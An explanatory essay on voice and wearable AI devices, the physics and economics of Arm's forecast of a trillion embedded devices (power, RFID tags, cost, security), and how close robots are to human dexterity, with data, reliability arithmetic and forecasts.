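Sal's alarm clock recognises only "yes" and "no". Hong describes a 1997 television programme in which AT&T demonstrated flight booking by voice. The system worked reasonably well if the caller spoke in clipped tones and used fixed sentence patterns. Language models have removed the need to speak this way, and several companies have used them to try voice interfaces again.

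The best-known failure is the AI Pin from Humane, a company founded by former Apple employees. The pin was a badge with a camera and microphone that answered spoken questions and projected text onto the wearer's palm. It cost $699, plus $24 a month for a subscription. The New York Times reported that Humane had about 10,000 orders by April 2024, when the device went on sale, compared with the 100,000 it hoped to sell that year. Reviewers found it slow and often wrong. In February 2025 HP agreed to buy most of Humane's assets for $116 million, and the pins stopped working at the end of that month.

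Humane wanted to free people from their phones, a goal Weiser might have shared. But its pin had to do everything a phone does, and it had no screen on which the wearer could check an answer or correct a mistake. Correcting a wrong answer took more attention than looking at a phone would have.

Home assistants have an easier job because they add to devices people already own. In 2025 Amazon began replacing Alexa with Alexa+, which is built on language models, and Google began a similar move from its Assistant to Gemini. Users can now describe what they want in ordinary words instead of memorising commands. This deals with part of Rogers's objection, since the assistant no longer has to guess a wish that its user can easily express. It helps much less with the harder part, which is deciding when to act or speak without being asked. An assistant that understands language better also still can't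 control a product whose maker won't allow it.

Smart glasses have sold best so far. EssilorLuxottica, which makes them with Meta, reported sales of more than seven million pairs in 2025, up from about two million in 2023 and 2024 combined. They succeed partly because they depend less on AI. They also work as ordinary glasses or sunglasses, and their camera and headphones are useful even when the assistant isn't. However, phone makers sell over a billion handsets a year, so glasses are not yet close to replacing phones. People nearby also have a reason to notice the computer, because the wearer has a camera on their face.

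OpenAI is making the most expensive attempt. In 2025 it agreed to buy io, a hardware company co-founded by Apple's former design chief Jony Ive, for about $6.5 billion. In February 2026 it told a court that it would not ship its first device before the end of February 2027.

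## What would a trillion embedded computers need?

Masayoshi Son's figure of a trillion devices is the largest in the forecast of computers in everyday objects. In June 2017, four months after Son's Barcelona speech, his chip company Arm published an economic case for it. *The route to a trillion devices* (Sparks, 2017) forecast that manufacturers would produce a trillion IoT devices between 2017 and 2035. Some would last for years, and others, such as smart bandages and tracking tags, only briefly.

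Arm later restated this as a different claim. Laudick, one of its marketing executives, wrote of progress towards "1 trillion connected devices by 2035", which sounds like a trillion in use at once. If production is steady, the two numbers are related by

number in use = number made per year × average life in years.

Making a trillion embedded computers over 20 years means making 50 billion a year. At that rate, 500 billion would be in use if the average device lasts ten years, but only 25 billion if it lasts six months. To keep a trillion devices working, each lasting ten years, factories would have to make 100 billion a year.

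### How many do factories make now?

| Product | Shipments per year | Share of 50 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Chips of every kind that use Arm's designs (average, 2017–2026) | About 29 billion | 58% |
| Microcontrollers of every kind (2025) | About 22 billion | 44% |
| Microcontrollers for connected devices (2024) | At most about 5 billion | 10% |
| RAIN radio tags (2025) | 42.7 billion | 85% |

The first row comes from two of Arm's own totals. Its customers had shipped more than 100 billion chips by July 2017 (Segars, *The Path to a Trillion Connected Devices*, 2017) and more than 350 billion by March 2026 (Arm, *Annual Report and Consolidated Financial Statements*, 2026). The totals include chips in phones, cars and supercomputers.

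The figure for microcontrollers is rougher. heise online's *Europe's microcontroller market leaders* gives an estimate of $22.1 billion for 2025 sales, and TechInsights' *McClean Report February 2025* (2025) forecast an average price of $1.01, so manufacturers sold about 22 billion chips. IoT Analytics estimates that sales of microcontrollers for connected devices were $5.1 billion in 2024. At that year's average price of $1.06, this would be 4.8 billion chips, but the number is probably lower because a chip with a radio tends to cost more.

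Only the radio tags come close to 50 billion a year. RAIN is the industry standard for the tags that shops attach to clothes. ABI Research says shipments fell 19.1% in 2025, from 52.8 billion, and calls this the first major decrease, which it attributes to weak retail demand. Part of the fall may come from a change in the count, because the RAIN Alliance included five manufacturers for 2024 (RAIN Alliance, 2025) but four for 2025.

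The alliance also says the market has grown 50% in four years, or about 11% a year. If that continues, manufacturers will ship another 780 billion tags between 2026 and 2035. With those already shipped since 2017, the total would be about a trillion. Krebs (2025), in *2025 RAIN RFID Market Report*, expects annual shipments to exceed 115 billion by 2029, but that would require growth of 28% a year.

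Arm's forecast could come true on time if every radio tag counts as a device. But an ordinary RAIN tag only returns a stored number, and few people would call it a computer. Without the tags, production of connected devices is closer to a tenth of the required rate.

### Ten microwatts each

A trillion working devices would need power in a trillion places. In promoting a low-power mobile standard, Arm wrote that devices using it may last ten years or more on a battery. At ten years each, owners of a trillion devices would have to replace

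1,000,000,000,000 ÷ (10 × 365) ≈ 274 million batteries a day.

If each replacement took five minutes, the job would occupy nearly three million people working eight hours every day of the year.

A common coin cell stores about 0.7 watt-hours. The table shows how long it would last at three levels of average power, and the total power a trillion devices would draw at each level.

| Power per device | Life on one coin cell | Power for a trillion | Comparison |
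|---|---|---|---|
| 10 microwatts | About 8 years | 10 megawatts | 1% of one of the largest AI data centres |
| 1 milliwatt | About 4 weeks | 1 gigawatt | One of the largest AI data centres |
| 1 watt | Less than an hour | 1 terawatt | More than a quarter of the world's electricity |

The world could easily generate enough electricity for a trillion devices that each use a milliwatt or less. The hard part is getting it to objects that have no plug, so engineers want devices to collect energy from their surroundings.

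Vullers and colleagues gave typical yields in a 2009 review, *Micropower energy harvesting*. A square centimetre of solar cell produces about 10 microwatts under indoor lighting and a thousand times as much in full sun. The same area of heat-harvesting material on a person's skin produces about 30 microwatts. Stray signals from mobile phone networks yield about 0.1 microwatts per square centimetre, so a device that uses 10 microwatts would need 100 square centimetres of antenna to run on them.

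Light and heat therefore suit a thermostat or a wristband, but not a carton inside a dark lorry. The power harvested also rarely matches what a device needs. In *How To Build A Trillion Connected Things*, Aitken (2017) warned that harvested current is often too small to run a device unless it is stored first. A sensor may collect energy for a minute to power a few milliseconds of radio transmission.

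### How a battery-free tag works

For objects in the dark, a nearby transmitter can supply the energy on purpose. With simple antennas and a clear path, the power that reaches a tag is

power received = power sent × (wavelength ÷ (4π × distance))².

American rules allow tag readers to transmit an effective 4 watts at a wavelength of about 33 centimetres. A tag ten metres away receives 27 microwatts, of which about 9 are usable if its circuits convert a third into electrical power. At 20 metres, it receives a quarter as much.

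In a RAIN tag, this current turns on the chip, which then switches the antenna between two electrical states. One state reflects more of the reader's signal than the other, and the reader decodes the changing reflection into a number. The tag produces no radio signal of its own, so it needs only a few microwatts.

Wiliot, an American-Israeli company, makes a more capable tag. According to Wiliot (2026), the latest version is about the size of a postage stamp, draws energy from radio transmissions in two frequency bands and broadcasts encrypted Bluetooth messages. It can therefore report temperature or humidity without anyone scanning it. The tag has to store energy between messages, and someone has to install transmitters to power it and receivers to pick up its messages.

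That equipment could use far more power than the tags themselves. If one 5-watt unit serves 1,000 tags, a trillion tags would need a billion units. Those units would draw 5 gigawatts, 500 times the 10 megawatts that the tags might use.

Walmart is running the largest retail trial of the idea. According to RFID Journal's *Walmart, Wiliot Partner for First Large-Scale Retail Use of Ambient IoT*, the retailer began with 500 locations and planned to expand to 4,600 stores and more than 40 distribution centres. Inklebarger (2026), in *Walmart to deploy 90 million Wiliot IoT tags by end of 2026*, reports that the tags monitor the temperature of perishable groceries. Walmart tags pallets, so shoppers will rarely see one of these computers. Reaching a trillion would take about 11,000 deployments of 90 million tags each.

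Mobile networks may eventually do some of this work. 3GPP, the body that writes mobile standards, included battery-free devices in its Release 19 specifications, largely completed in 2025. The simplest of these devices use about a microwatt and reflect a signal, much as a RAIN tag does. Their range is tens of metres at most, so existing masts several streets away couldn't reach them, and operators would need equipment inside warehouses, shops and homes.

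### What became of smart dust

Engineers have tried before to make computers small enough to scatter. In the late 1990s Kris Pister and his colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed "smart dust", wireless sensors one cubic millimetre in size, and the American military's research agency paid for the work. In a 2001 demonstration in the Californian desert, a small drone dropped sensors beside a road and they detected passing vehicles, though they were far bigger than dust.

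The processor could shrink, but the parts that collect and send energy work less well as they get smaller. By the indoor figure above, a one-square-millimetre solar cell would yield 0.1 microwatts. An efficient antenna for ordinary Bluetooth is several centimetres long, and a much smaller one wastes most of its power. In 2018 engineers at the University of Michigan built a computer 0.3 millimetres across, but it ran on light from a base station and lost its program whenever that light went out.

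Pister's company, Dust Networks, succeeded by giving up on making its sensors tiny. It sold battery-powered wireless networks for factories and pipelines, where fist-sized sensors are small enough and cables would be expensive. The chipmaker Linear Technology bought the company in 2011.

### Chips that cost cents

Arm's forecast also depended on a very low price for connectivity modules. In *White Paper*, a summary on the company's blog, Sparks (2017) put total spending on them between 2017 and 2035 at $750 billion, or 75 cents per device for a trillion devices.

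Today's average microcontroller alone costs more than that, and the price hasn't been falling steadily. In mid-2015 the McClean Report forecast an average price of 65 cents and sales of 25.4 billion, according to I-Connect007's *Microcontroller Unit Shipments Surge but Falling Prices Sap Sales Growth*. The same series forecast $1.01 for 2025, and sales had apparently not grown. The mix of products has changed, and the simplest microcontrollers sell for a few cents, so these figures don't rule out a cheap chip. But they show that customers have been buying more capable chips, while the forecast of a trillion computers depended on their buying vastly more of the simplest.

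Radio tags have become cheaper, as expected. Early RAIN tags could cost $1.50 each, according to Arm's *The Connected, Intelligent… Sweater*, and a large buyer now pays a few cents. They are cheap because the chip is tiny and has almost no circuitry on it.

Another approach is to make chips without silicon. PragmatIC, a British company, prints circuits on thin plastic using a metal oxide as the semiconductor. The process is simpler than making silicon chips, and the circuits bend, so they could go on a bottle or a bandage. *A natively flexible 32-bit Arm microprocessor* (Biggs et al., *Nature*, 2021) describes a working processor of this kind that ran at 29 kilohertz and used 21 milliwatts. Its program was fixed at the factory. *Bendable non-silicon RISC-V microprocessor* (Ozer et al., *Nature*, 2024) describes one that people can program. It ran at 60 kilohertz on less than 6 milliwatts,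 and the researchers estimated that it could cost less than a dollar.

These plastic chips are thousands of times slower than a cheap silicon microcontroller and use too much power. At 6 milliwatts each, a trillion would draw 6 gigawatts. Current flows through them all the time because they have only one type of transistor, whereas silicon chips pair two types so that hardly any current flows except when they switch. To average 10 microwatts, the 2024 processor could run for only one second in every ten minutes. That may be enough for a label that checks whether milk has gone sour, but the label would still need a sensor, a radio and a source of power.

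### Costs that don't shrink with the chip

Sparks expected spending on IoT systems to reach $1 trillion a year by 2035, more than the 19-year total for connectivity modules. Much of that money would have to go on things other than modules. The accompanying slides, Arm's *The route to a trillion devices* (2017), list installation, device management, network access and data hosting among the costs, and assume that the whole-life cost of a typical system will fall by 65% by 2035.

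Installation is the least likely of these costs to fall that far. If a worker paid $20 an hour takes five minutes to attach and register a device, the labour costs $1.67, more than twice the 75 cents for the module. Even battery-free tags need people on site. Wiliot (2026) relies on AT&T for design, installation, tagging and maintenance, and SecurityInfoWatch's *Wiliot and Velociti Partner to Accelerate Large-Scale Deployment of Physical AI* describes a second contractor that has surveyed and tested more than 500 sites. Factories can avoid most of this labour by building the device into the product, as clothing makers already do with tags. Reaching a trillion devices would almost certainly require this.

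Mobile subscriptions would be too expensive for most of the devices. Operators now earn €0.31 a month per device, and at that rate a trillion devices would cost €3.7 trillion a year to connect. Most would instead have to send their data over short distances to shared equipment.

Every programmable device also needs someone to fix its software, or attackers can take it over. In 2016 a program called Mirai searched the internet for cameras, video recorders and routers, and tried about 60 common factory-set usernames and passwords on each. At its peak it controlled around 600,000 devices, less than a millionth of a trillion. That October its operators used part of this network to flood Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, with traffic. Many Americans lost access to Twitter, Netflix and other services for much of the day.

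The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which became law in 2024, makes manufacturers responsible for the security of their products. It bans products with known exploitable flaws and requires secure default settings. Manufacturers must supply security updates for at least five years, unless people would normally use the product for less time. As adopted, the law requires manufacturers to report attacks and serious flaws from September 2026 and to meet most other requirements from December 2027. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

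Mirai spread mainly because the makers of cheap cameras bore none of the cost of an attack. The law addresses that, but it also makes a 75-cent computer harder to sell at a profit. IoT Analytics reports that chipmakers are adding hardware that checks software before running it and stores encryption keys. This helps a device accept genuine updates, but the manufacturer must still employ people to write them. A chip whose program nobody can change avoids that expense and can't be taken over by malware like Mirai, but any flaw in it is permanent.

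Compatibility is a smaller problem for tags than for smart homes, since a tag has only a few simple functions. Still, ordinary phones can't read RAIN tags, which need specialised readers. The RAIN Alliance says business phones with built-in readers are already on sale and shops are waiting for consumer models. It also expects demand from the EU's Digital Product Passport, a rule that will require manufacturers to attach data about materials and environmental impact to many goods.

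Phones that read tags would be useful to recyclers and shoppers, but they would also reduce privacy. Anyone with a reader can use the tag in a coat to identify the coat, and so perhaps its wearer. Few people own a reader now, which gives wearers some protection that tag-reading phones would weaken. Shops could permanently disable tags at the till using a command in the RAIN standard, but owners would then lose the tags' repair and recycling uses.

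The discarded cells would add little to the world's electronic waste by weight. A coin cell weighs about 3 grams, so 274 million a day come to 300,000 tonnes a year, about 0.5% of the 62 million tonnes of electronic waste the world produced in 2022. But they would be hard to collect, because they would be spread through a trillion objects and few people would take a milk carton apart to remove one.

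### A language model in every object

Many recent products offer conversation, which takes far more memory and energy than sensing does. A language model's size in memory is roughly

number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8 bytes.

A small model with a billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) takes up 500 megabytes when each parameter is compressed to 4 bits. The STM32N6, a microcontroller that STMicroelectronics launched in 2024 specifically for AI, has 4.2 megabytes of working memory, less than a hundredth of that.

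Designers can add memory chips, but reading from them takes energy. The processor normally has to read every parameter to produce each token. At about 5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per bit, a typical figure for low-power memory, reading 4 billion bits takes 0.02 joules. A device that harvests 10 microwatts would need 33 minutes to collect that much, and more than a day to collect enough for a 50-token reply. At ten tokens a second, a conversational speed, reading the memory alone takes 0.2 watts, which a phone or a plugged-in speaker can supply but a tag or a door sensor can't.

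Better compression will help. If engineers made models ten times as efficient, the harvesting device would still need more than three minutes per token.

Objects can do a lot with much smaller models trained for a single task. A network that recognises a few spoken commands fits in less than 100 kilobytes. Arm gives the example of an electronic door lock whose camera identifies known faces. Such models can also trigger a larger one only when it's needed, so a speaker doesn't have to process every sound in the room with a language model.

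The larger model can run on a phone, on a hub that serves the whole house, or in a data centre. Sending a short text message by radio takes thousands of times less energy than generating a reply on the device. But the object stops conversing when the connection fails or the company closes the service, as happened with Humane's pin.

Using remote models also shifts demand for electricity from the objects to data centres. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that a typical ChatGPT query used about 0.3 watt-hours. If each of a trillion objects made one such query a day, data centres would need 12.5 gigawatts to answer them, over a thousand times what the objects would draw at 10 microwatts each. Most of the objects, however, would be labels on shirts and crates, which would not need to query a model.

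## How close are robots to human physical skill?

The best robots of 2026 fold shirts, make espresso and follow instructions in kitchens they have never seen. They are slower than people and fail much more often, and many have two-fingered grippers instead of hands.

### Moravec's paradox

When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, a person had to move its pieces. Physical Intelligence, an American company that develops AI for robots, writes in *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) that language models can solve olympiad mathematics problems but can't write down the answer with a pencil.

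Moravec described this pattern in *Mind Children*. He found it fairly easy to make a computer match an adult on an intelligence test, but very hard to give it a one-year-old's ability to see and move. He argued that evolution has been refining sight and movement in animals for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent, so the skills that feel effortless depend on the most elaborate machinery. People can also write down the rules of chess, but hardly anyone can explain how to tie a shoelace in enough detail for a machine to do it.

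Moravec expected more computing power to close the gap. A single H100 chip, which exceeds his estimate for a whole brain, can now run the main network of a leading robot model. Yet robots still can't match a toddler's dexterity, according to *Physical Learning for Robotics* (Posa, 2025). Robots therefore need more than computing power. The internet supplied language models with huge amounts of text, but it holds almost no record of the forces and joint movements people use when they handle things.

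The paradox also makes robot videos easy to misread. Speakers at a conference covered by Fortune (2025) warned that robots that can do a backflip may still struggle to climb stairs or pick up a glass of water.

### How robots learn to move

Most robots now learn hand skills from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely. The operator may move a second copy of the robot, which the first mirrors, or use a headset and handheld controllers. In roboticist Benjie Holson's account, quoted by Brooks in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), operators repeat an activity of 10 to 30 seconds hundreds of times while a computer records the camera images and the robot's movements. A neural network then learns to predict the operator's next movement from the images.

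A robot trained only on operators' demonstrations can't do better than the operators did through the controls. It may also end up in a situation that no demonstration covered. Physical Intelligence addressed both problems in its November 2025 model, π∗0.6, by adding corrections from operators and practice on real robots. On some of the hardest tasks, these additions more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate.

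Robots can also practise in simulation, using reinforcement learning. A program tries many variations of a movement and favours those that earn a higher reward, such as one given for walking further without falling. Thousands of virtual robots can practise at once without breaking anything, and engineers vary the simulated weights and friction so that the skill will still work on a real robot.

Simulation works well for walking, flying and backflips but poorly for handling objects, as the Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg explains in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025). Handling depends on exactly where surfaces touch, how they deform, and how friction varies with their microscopic texture. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. So a backflip, which involves only the robot's own body and the floor, can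 be easier than pouring a drink. Stairs are a less clear case, since Goldberg includes robot dogs walking down them among the things that are fairly easy to simulate.

### From camera image to motor command

A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and an instruction, such as "clean the kitchen", and produces a robot's movements. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues) describes one that Physical Intelligence released in April 2026. It has about five billion parameters, most of which come from a Google model already trained on images and text.

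1. A planning model turns the request into a smaller step, such as "open the fridge door".
2. An image generator can then draw what the robot's cameras should see once the step is nearly done. It takes about 1.25 seconds to do this, and it draws new pictures every four seconds, or sooner if the step changes.
3. The main model receives these pictures, views from up to four cameras, several frames from the past few seconds, the positions of the robot's joints and the written instruction.
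4. A smaller network inside the model starts with random numbers and refines them in five rounds into 50 successive positions for the joints. On most of the company's robots, this covers one second of movement.
5. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 positions, which takes 0.3 or 0.5 seconds. Meanwhile the model computes the next batch from newer images, in 38 to 127 milliseconds.
6. A simple controller at each joint converts the target position into a push from the motor.

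The usual rule for such a controller is

motor force = a × (target position − actual position) − b × speed,

where a and b are fixed numbers. The first part drives the joint towards its target, and the second slows it down so that it doesn't overshoot.

The instruction in step 3 also specifies how well the robot should do the job. During training, the company labels each recording with its length, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. When the robot is working, the instruction specifies quality 5, no mistakes and a time as short as those of the fastest 15% of recordings. The model can therefore learn from clumsy attempts without copying them.

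Ai and colleagues tested this by training eight models to fold T-shirts and shorts. They used the best 30%, 50% or 80% of their recordings, or all of them, each with and without labels. Adding poorer recordings could make the robot worse without labels, but with labels it kept improving as more recordings were added, even though their average quality fell. Labels therefore make failed attempts, which robots produce in large numbers, useful as training data.

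### The best results of 2025 and 2026

Published success rates depend heavily on how familiar the task is. Google DeepMind reported in March 2025 that its Gemini Robotics model succeeded 79% of the time on a set of long, delicate tasks and every time at packing a lunch box. Before the test, it had trained on thousands of demonstrations of each task. Without such preparation, Physical Intelligence's π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks in its training data. On new tasks, or familiar tasks with an unfamiliar robot, it succeeds 60 to 80% of the time.

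| Test of π0.7 | What was new to the robot | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Laundry, espresso and box building | Nothing about the task | About as good as models specially trained for each task |
| Folding a T-shirt laid flat, with large industrial arms | Folding any laundry with those arms | 80% success |
| 14 sequences of three to six instructions | Four kitchens and two bedrooms | Clearly better than two earlier models |
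| Cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer | The task | Too complex from a single request, but possible with step-by-step instructions |

For comparison with the T-shirt result, the company asked ten of its most experienced operators to fold shirts by remote control with the same industrial arms. The operators had an average of 375 hours of teleoperation experience, but they had never folded a shirt with those arms and got no practice beforehand. They succeeded 80.6% of the time over 30 attempts.

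The match is impressive as a test of moving a skill from one robot to another. It doesn't show that robots fold shirts as well as people do, because people using their own hands hardly ever fail to fold a flat T-shirt. The estimate is also imprecise, since a success rate of about 80% over only 30 attempts is compatible with a true rate from 63 to 90%.

One example prompt in the paper specifies about 2,000 control steps for folding a shirt, which gives a rough idea of speed. That is 40 seconds on the company's lightweight arms, which take 50 steps a second, and 100 seconds on the industrial arms, which take 20. A practised person needs about ten seconds.

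The score for the unfamiliar kitchens and bedrooms is the share of individual instructions that the robot followed, so it is higher than the share of whole sequences completed. A robot that follows 90% of instructions would complete only about 53% of six-instruction sequences (0.9^6). Ai and colleagues also admit that they can't be sure which tasks are new, because their data is so large that it may contain similar movements under another name.

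The clearest sign of fast progress is robots' performance in the "robot Olympics", which Holson proposed in 2025. Its fifteen everyday tasks, such as hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out, were meant to be too hard for robots with only cameras and simple grippers. Physical Intelligence retrained its latest model for the challenge, and Holson, who said he had "wildly underestimated" such robots, told Scientific American that robots had done almost all of the tasks within three months. Koetsier, in *The Robot Olympics Will Have Zero Sports. Here’s Why*, points out some shortcuts, such as a wooden block in place of dog mess. But by April 2026, Physical Intelligence's π0.7 model could, without extra training, make a peanut butter sandwich, turn a shirt the right way out and drive through a self-closing door about as well as specially trained models.

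### Who is controlling the robot?

Viewers can learn little from a video of a robot at work unless the company says whether a person was controlling it. Brooks wrote in January 2026 that makers of humanoid robots release videos of the machines handling objects on their own, but use a remote operator whenever they demonstrate such handling in person. Their plans for robots in customers' homes also relied on remote operators.

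People can also give a robot partial help. In the air fryer test, π0.7 produced every movement itself, but a person told it what to do next, as in "pick up the sweet potato". After the researchers trained the planning model on those instructions, the robot did about as well autonomously, though on a task it had already been coached through.

When robots are used commercially, people usually stay on call to intervene. A company that packs orders with Physical Intelligence's models reports that each new version has been faster and more reliable, and that its remote intervention team, which it still has, is less tired (Physical Intelligence). For a customer, the number of interventions per hour is more useful than a video of the robot, because it determines how many robots one employee can supervise.

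### The case from touch

Brooks, whose predictions for specific dates have held up better than the promises he was responding to, thinks current training methods won't give robots human dexterity. His main reason is that dexterity depends on touch. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light pressure, with roughly 1,000 at each fingertip. In an experiment by the Swedish neuroscientist Roland Johansson, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long.

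Brooks argues that AI's earlier successes depended on engineers knowing which parts of a signal matter. Speech recognition systems usually start with sound divided into frequency bands, using methods that telephone engineers developed to keep speech intelligible. Image recognition systems start with pixels arranged in a grid, and their first layers imitate part of an animal's visual system. People have long recorded and transmitted sounds and pictures, but nobody has a comparable way to record touch and play it back. In 2025, the humanoid robot makers Figure and Tesla were nevertheless turning to training on video of people's hands.

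He also thinks the robots are learning the wrong thing. They mostly learn to map sensor readings directly to movements, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it.

The robot Olympics weakened the first argument. In September 2025 Brooks had quoted Holson's list of what the robots lacked: force feedback at the wrist, fine control of the fingers, a sense of touch, and precision better than one to three centimetres. Holson later visited Physical Intelligence and learned that its robots had done most of his tasks without force sensors. Cameras on the wrists can replace some of the missing information by showing cloth bunching or a jar lid turning. A model can also roughly estimate force from the positions of the joints, because an arm that meets resistance stops short of its target.

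The match experiment is weaker evidence that robots need touch than it first appears, because the woman did light the match without feeling in her fingertips, although much more slowly. But she could still feel with the rest of her hand and sense the force in her muscles, so robots without force sensors get less feedback than she did.

Brooks's argument remains strong for tasks that a camera can't see or that depend on judging force, such as finding keys at the bottom of a bag or helping a frail person out of bed. Researchers have made some progress on collecting the missing touch data. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Pulkit Agrawal's group built a glove with a robot hand fixed parallel to the wearer's own. As the wearer controls the robot hand, its sensors record what it touches. Brooks's second argument is also somewhat weaker now, because π0.7 has a separate planning model,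 though it still has no touch readings to use in adjusting the plan.

### The 100,000-year data gap

Goldberg's objection concerns the amount of data. He puts the text and images used to train a large vision-language model at about 100,000 years' worth, meaning that a person would need that long to read or view them. A rough check on text alone gives a similar figure. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, or some 11 trillion words. At 240 words a minute, without a break, reading them would take

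11 trillion ÷ (240 × 60 × 24 × 365) ≈ 87,000 years.

Robots need video matched with the commands that moved them. The largest such dataset Goldberg knew of in August 2025 held about one year of recordings, which many people and robots had collected in under a year. If a general-purpose robot needs as much data as a language model, then at that rate it would take

100,000 years of data ÷ 1 year of data collected per year = 100,000 years.

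He doubts that other sources can fill the gap soon. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but nobody can reliably recover exact finger movements from flat images.

Companies have since sped up data collection. IBM's *The data gap that's holding back robotics* reports that Scale AI, which supplies training data, gathered more than 100,000 hours in 2025, or about 11 years of continuous recording. *ActionCodec2* (2026) cites a Xiaomi model trained on a similar amount. Generalist, an American robotics company, reported 270,000 hours in November 2025, or 31 years, and said it was adding 10,000 hours a week. At that rate, collecting Goldberg's 100,000 years of data would take about 1,700 years.

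Even that figure assumes the rate never rises. Generalist's total would reach 100,000 years of data in 2037 if it doubled every year, and in 2033 if it trebled. The date depends much more on the growth rate than on the starting total.

It also depends on how much data robots need, which nobody knows. They may need less than language models did, because models such as π0.7 can already recognize a mug and interpret the word "open" before they are trained on robot data. The number of hours recorded is also a poor measure of how useful the data is for training. Ai and colleagues removed the most varied fifth of their robot data from one model's training and a random fifth from another's. The model trained without the most varied data did much worse on new tasks.

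Goldberg's solution is to put robots to work and collect data from them while they operate. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, has gathered 22 years of data in four years while its machines sorted more than 100 million packages. Better data improves the robots, more customers buy them, and the robots then collect more data. He recommends first making robots reliable enough to sell by combining AI with older engineering methods that calculate movements from geometry and physics.

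The weakness of this plan is that the data lack variety, because a sorting machine records mostly sorting. Goldberg expects companies to move gradually from one job to similar ones, such as from sorting packages to stacking them, so it could be a long time before robots can do laundry.

### Why 99% is not enough

A household job has many small steps, and an early failure can spoil the later ones. If a robot succeeds at each step with probability p and can't recover from a failure, its chance of completing 100 steps is p^100. The probabilities multiply in the same way in LeCun's argument about language models.

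| Success per step | Success over 100 steps |
|---|---|
| 99% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 90% |
| 99.99% | 99% |

A robot that succeeds at each step 99% of the time looks nearly perfect in a short video but would fail at most long jobs, because the chance of failure grows with every step. The same is true across whole tasks. A robot that completes each of ten daily chores 90% of the time would get through all ten on only 35% of days.

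A robot that can recover from failures is much more likely to finish a long task. Suppose it still fails at 1% of steps, but notices nine out of ten failures and gets one more try. It then completes 100 steps about 90% of the time, roughly as often as a robot that fails a tenth as often and can't retry. Training on mistakes and corrections is therefore especially valuable. But a second try doesn't help when the failure can't be undone, such as when the robot drops a glass and breaks it.

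How reliable a robot must be depends on how much harm a failure would do. Goldberg writes that Ambi's machines drop a package a few times an hour. His totals of 100 million packages and 22 years imply about 520 packages an hour, so three drops an hour would mean a success rate of 99.4%. That is good enough for a commercial product because a worker can pick up a dropped package, but it would be far too low for carrying a baby or a pan of hot oil.

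Very high reliability also takes a long time to prove. To be 95% confident that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, testers need about 3,000 consecutive successes. Thirty perfect attempts would rule out only failure rates above about 10%. Long runs are therefore more informative than short clips. Physical Intelligence ran π∗0.6 for a whole day making espresso, and for hours folding unfamiliar laundry in an unfamiliar home. These were the company's own tests, and to judge reliability from them, a reader needs to know how many times the robot failed as well as how long it ran.

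### What driverless cars suggest

Driverless cars are the best precedent for how long it takes to turn a good demonstration into a reliable service. In 1995 a car from Carnegie Mellon University steered itself for 98% of a trip of about 2,800 miles across the United States, while researchers worked the accelerator and brakes. In 2005 five driverless vehicles finished a 132-mile race in the desert. In 2009 Google started the project that became Waymo. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public around Phoenix in 2020, 25 years after the cross-country trip.

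Remote staff still support the service, but they can handle only so many requests at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals, but they sometimes sent requests for remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. Too many requests arrived at once, and waiting cars blocked junctions until the company suspended the service (Brooks). Multiplying success rates works only if failures are independent, but a power cut or software fault can affect every robot in a city at once.

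Physical Intelligence showed a robot tidying unfamiliar kitchens and bedrooms in April 2025 (Physical Intelligence). Driverless cars took 11 years to become a dependable service from the start of Google's project, or 15 years from the desert race. If household robots take as long from the 2025 demonstration, a dependable service would arrive between 2036 and 2040.

Robots could progress faster than driverless cars have. Researchers have much better AI than they had in 2009, and a robot that is unsure can usually stop without endangering anyone. Dropping a sock does no harm, but driverless cars have to be as safe as American drivers, who cover roughly 80 million miles for each road death.

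But driving is a narrower job than housework. It mostly involves steering, accelerating and braking while keeping the car from touching anything, whereas a household robot has to handle objects all day, and every home is arranged differently. The comparison suggests that robots will do single jobs in tidy places before they can do most of the housework.

### Forecasts for particular tasks

Forecasts for single tasks are easier to check than forecasts for a "human-level robot", though few experts give them.

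| Who | Stated | Task | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, median in AI Impacts' first survey | 2016 | Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop employee | About 2022 |
| Brooks | January 2018 | Find the way around almost any American home | Laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2026, expensive product no earlier than 2030 |
| Brooks | January 2018 | Dexterous robot hands generally available | Between 2030 and 2040 |
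| Brooks | March 2025 | Robot hands in real use that are anywhere near human dexterity | After 2036 |
| Brooks | September 2025 | First profitable use of humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity | More than ten years away |
| Elon Musk of Tesla and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, as summarised by The Robot Report | 2025 | Humanoids that perform surgery, replace factory workers or serve in homes | Within a few years |
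| Metaculus | July 2026 | Assemble a model car from instructions, as part of a wider AI test | October 2032 |

Goldberg expects general-purpose robots to become common eventually but doesn't say when. Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, wouldn't tell a reporter when a system based on π0.7 might be ready for customers (BusinessGhana).

The laundry forecast was too early. Four years after its date, π0.7 was folding shirts about as reliably as remote operators on unfamiliar arms. The requested times of 40 to 100 seconds are four to ten times as long as a practised person needs, so the robot's speed would have to double two to three times to match a person's. Since one change in training more than doubled output on some of the company's hardest tasks, a robot could plausibly fold flat T-shirts at human speed before 2030. A basket of tangled clothes would take longer, because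 the robot has to find the sleeves first.

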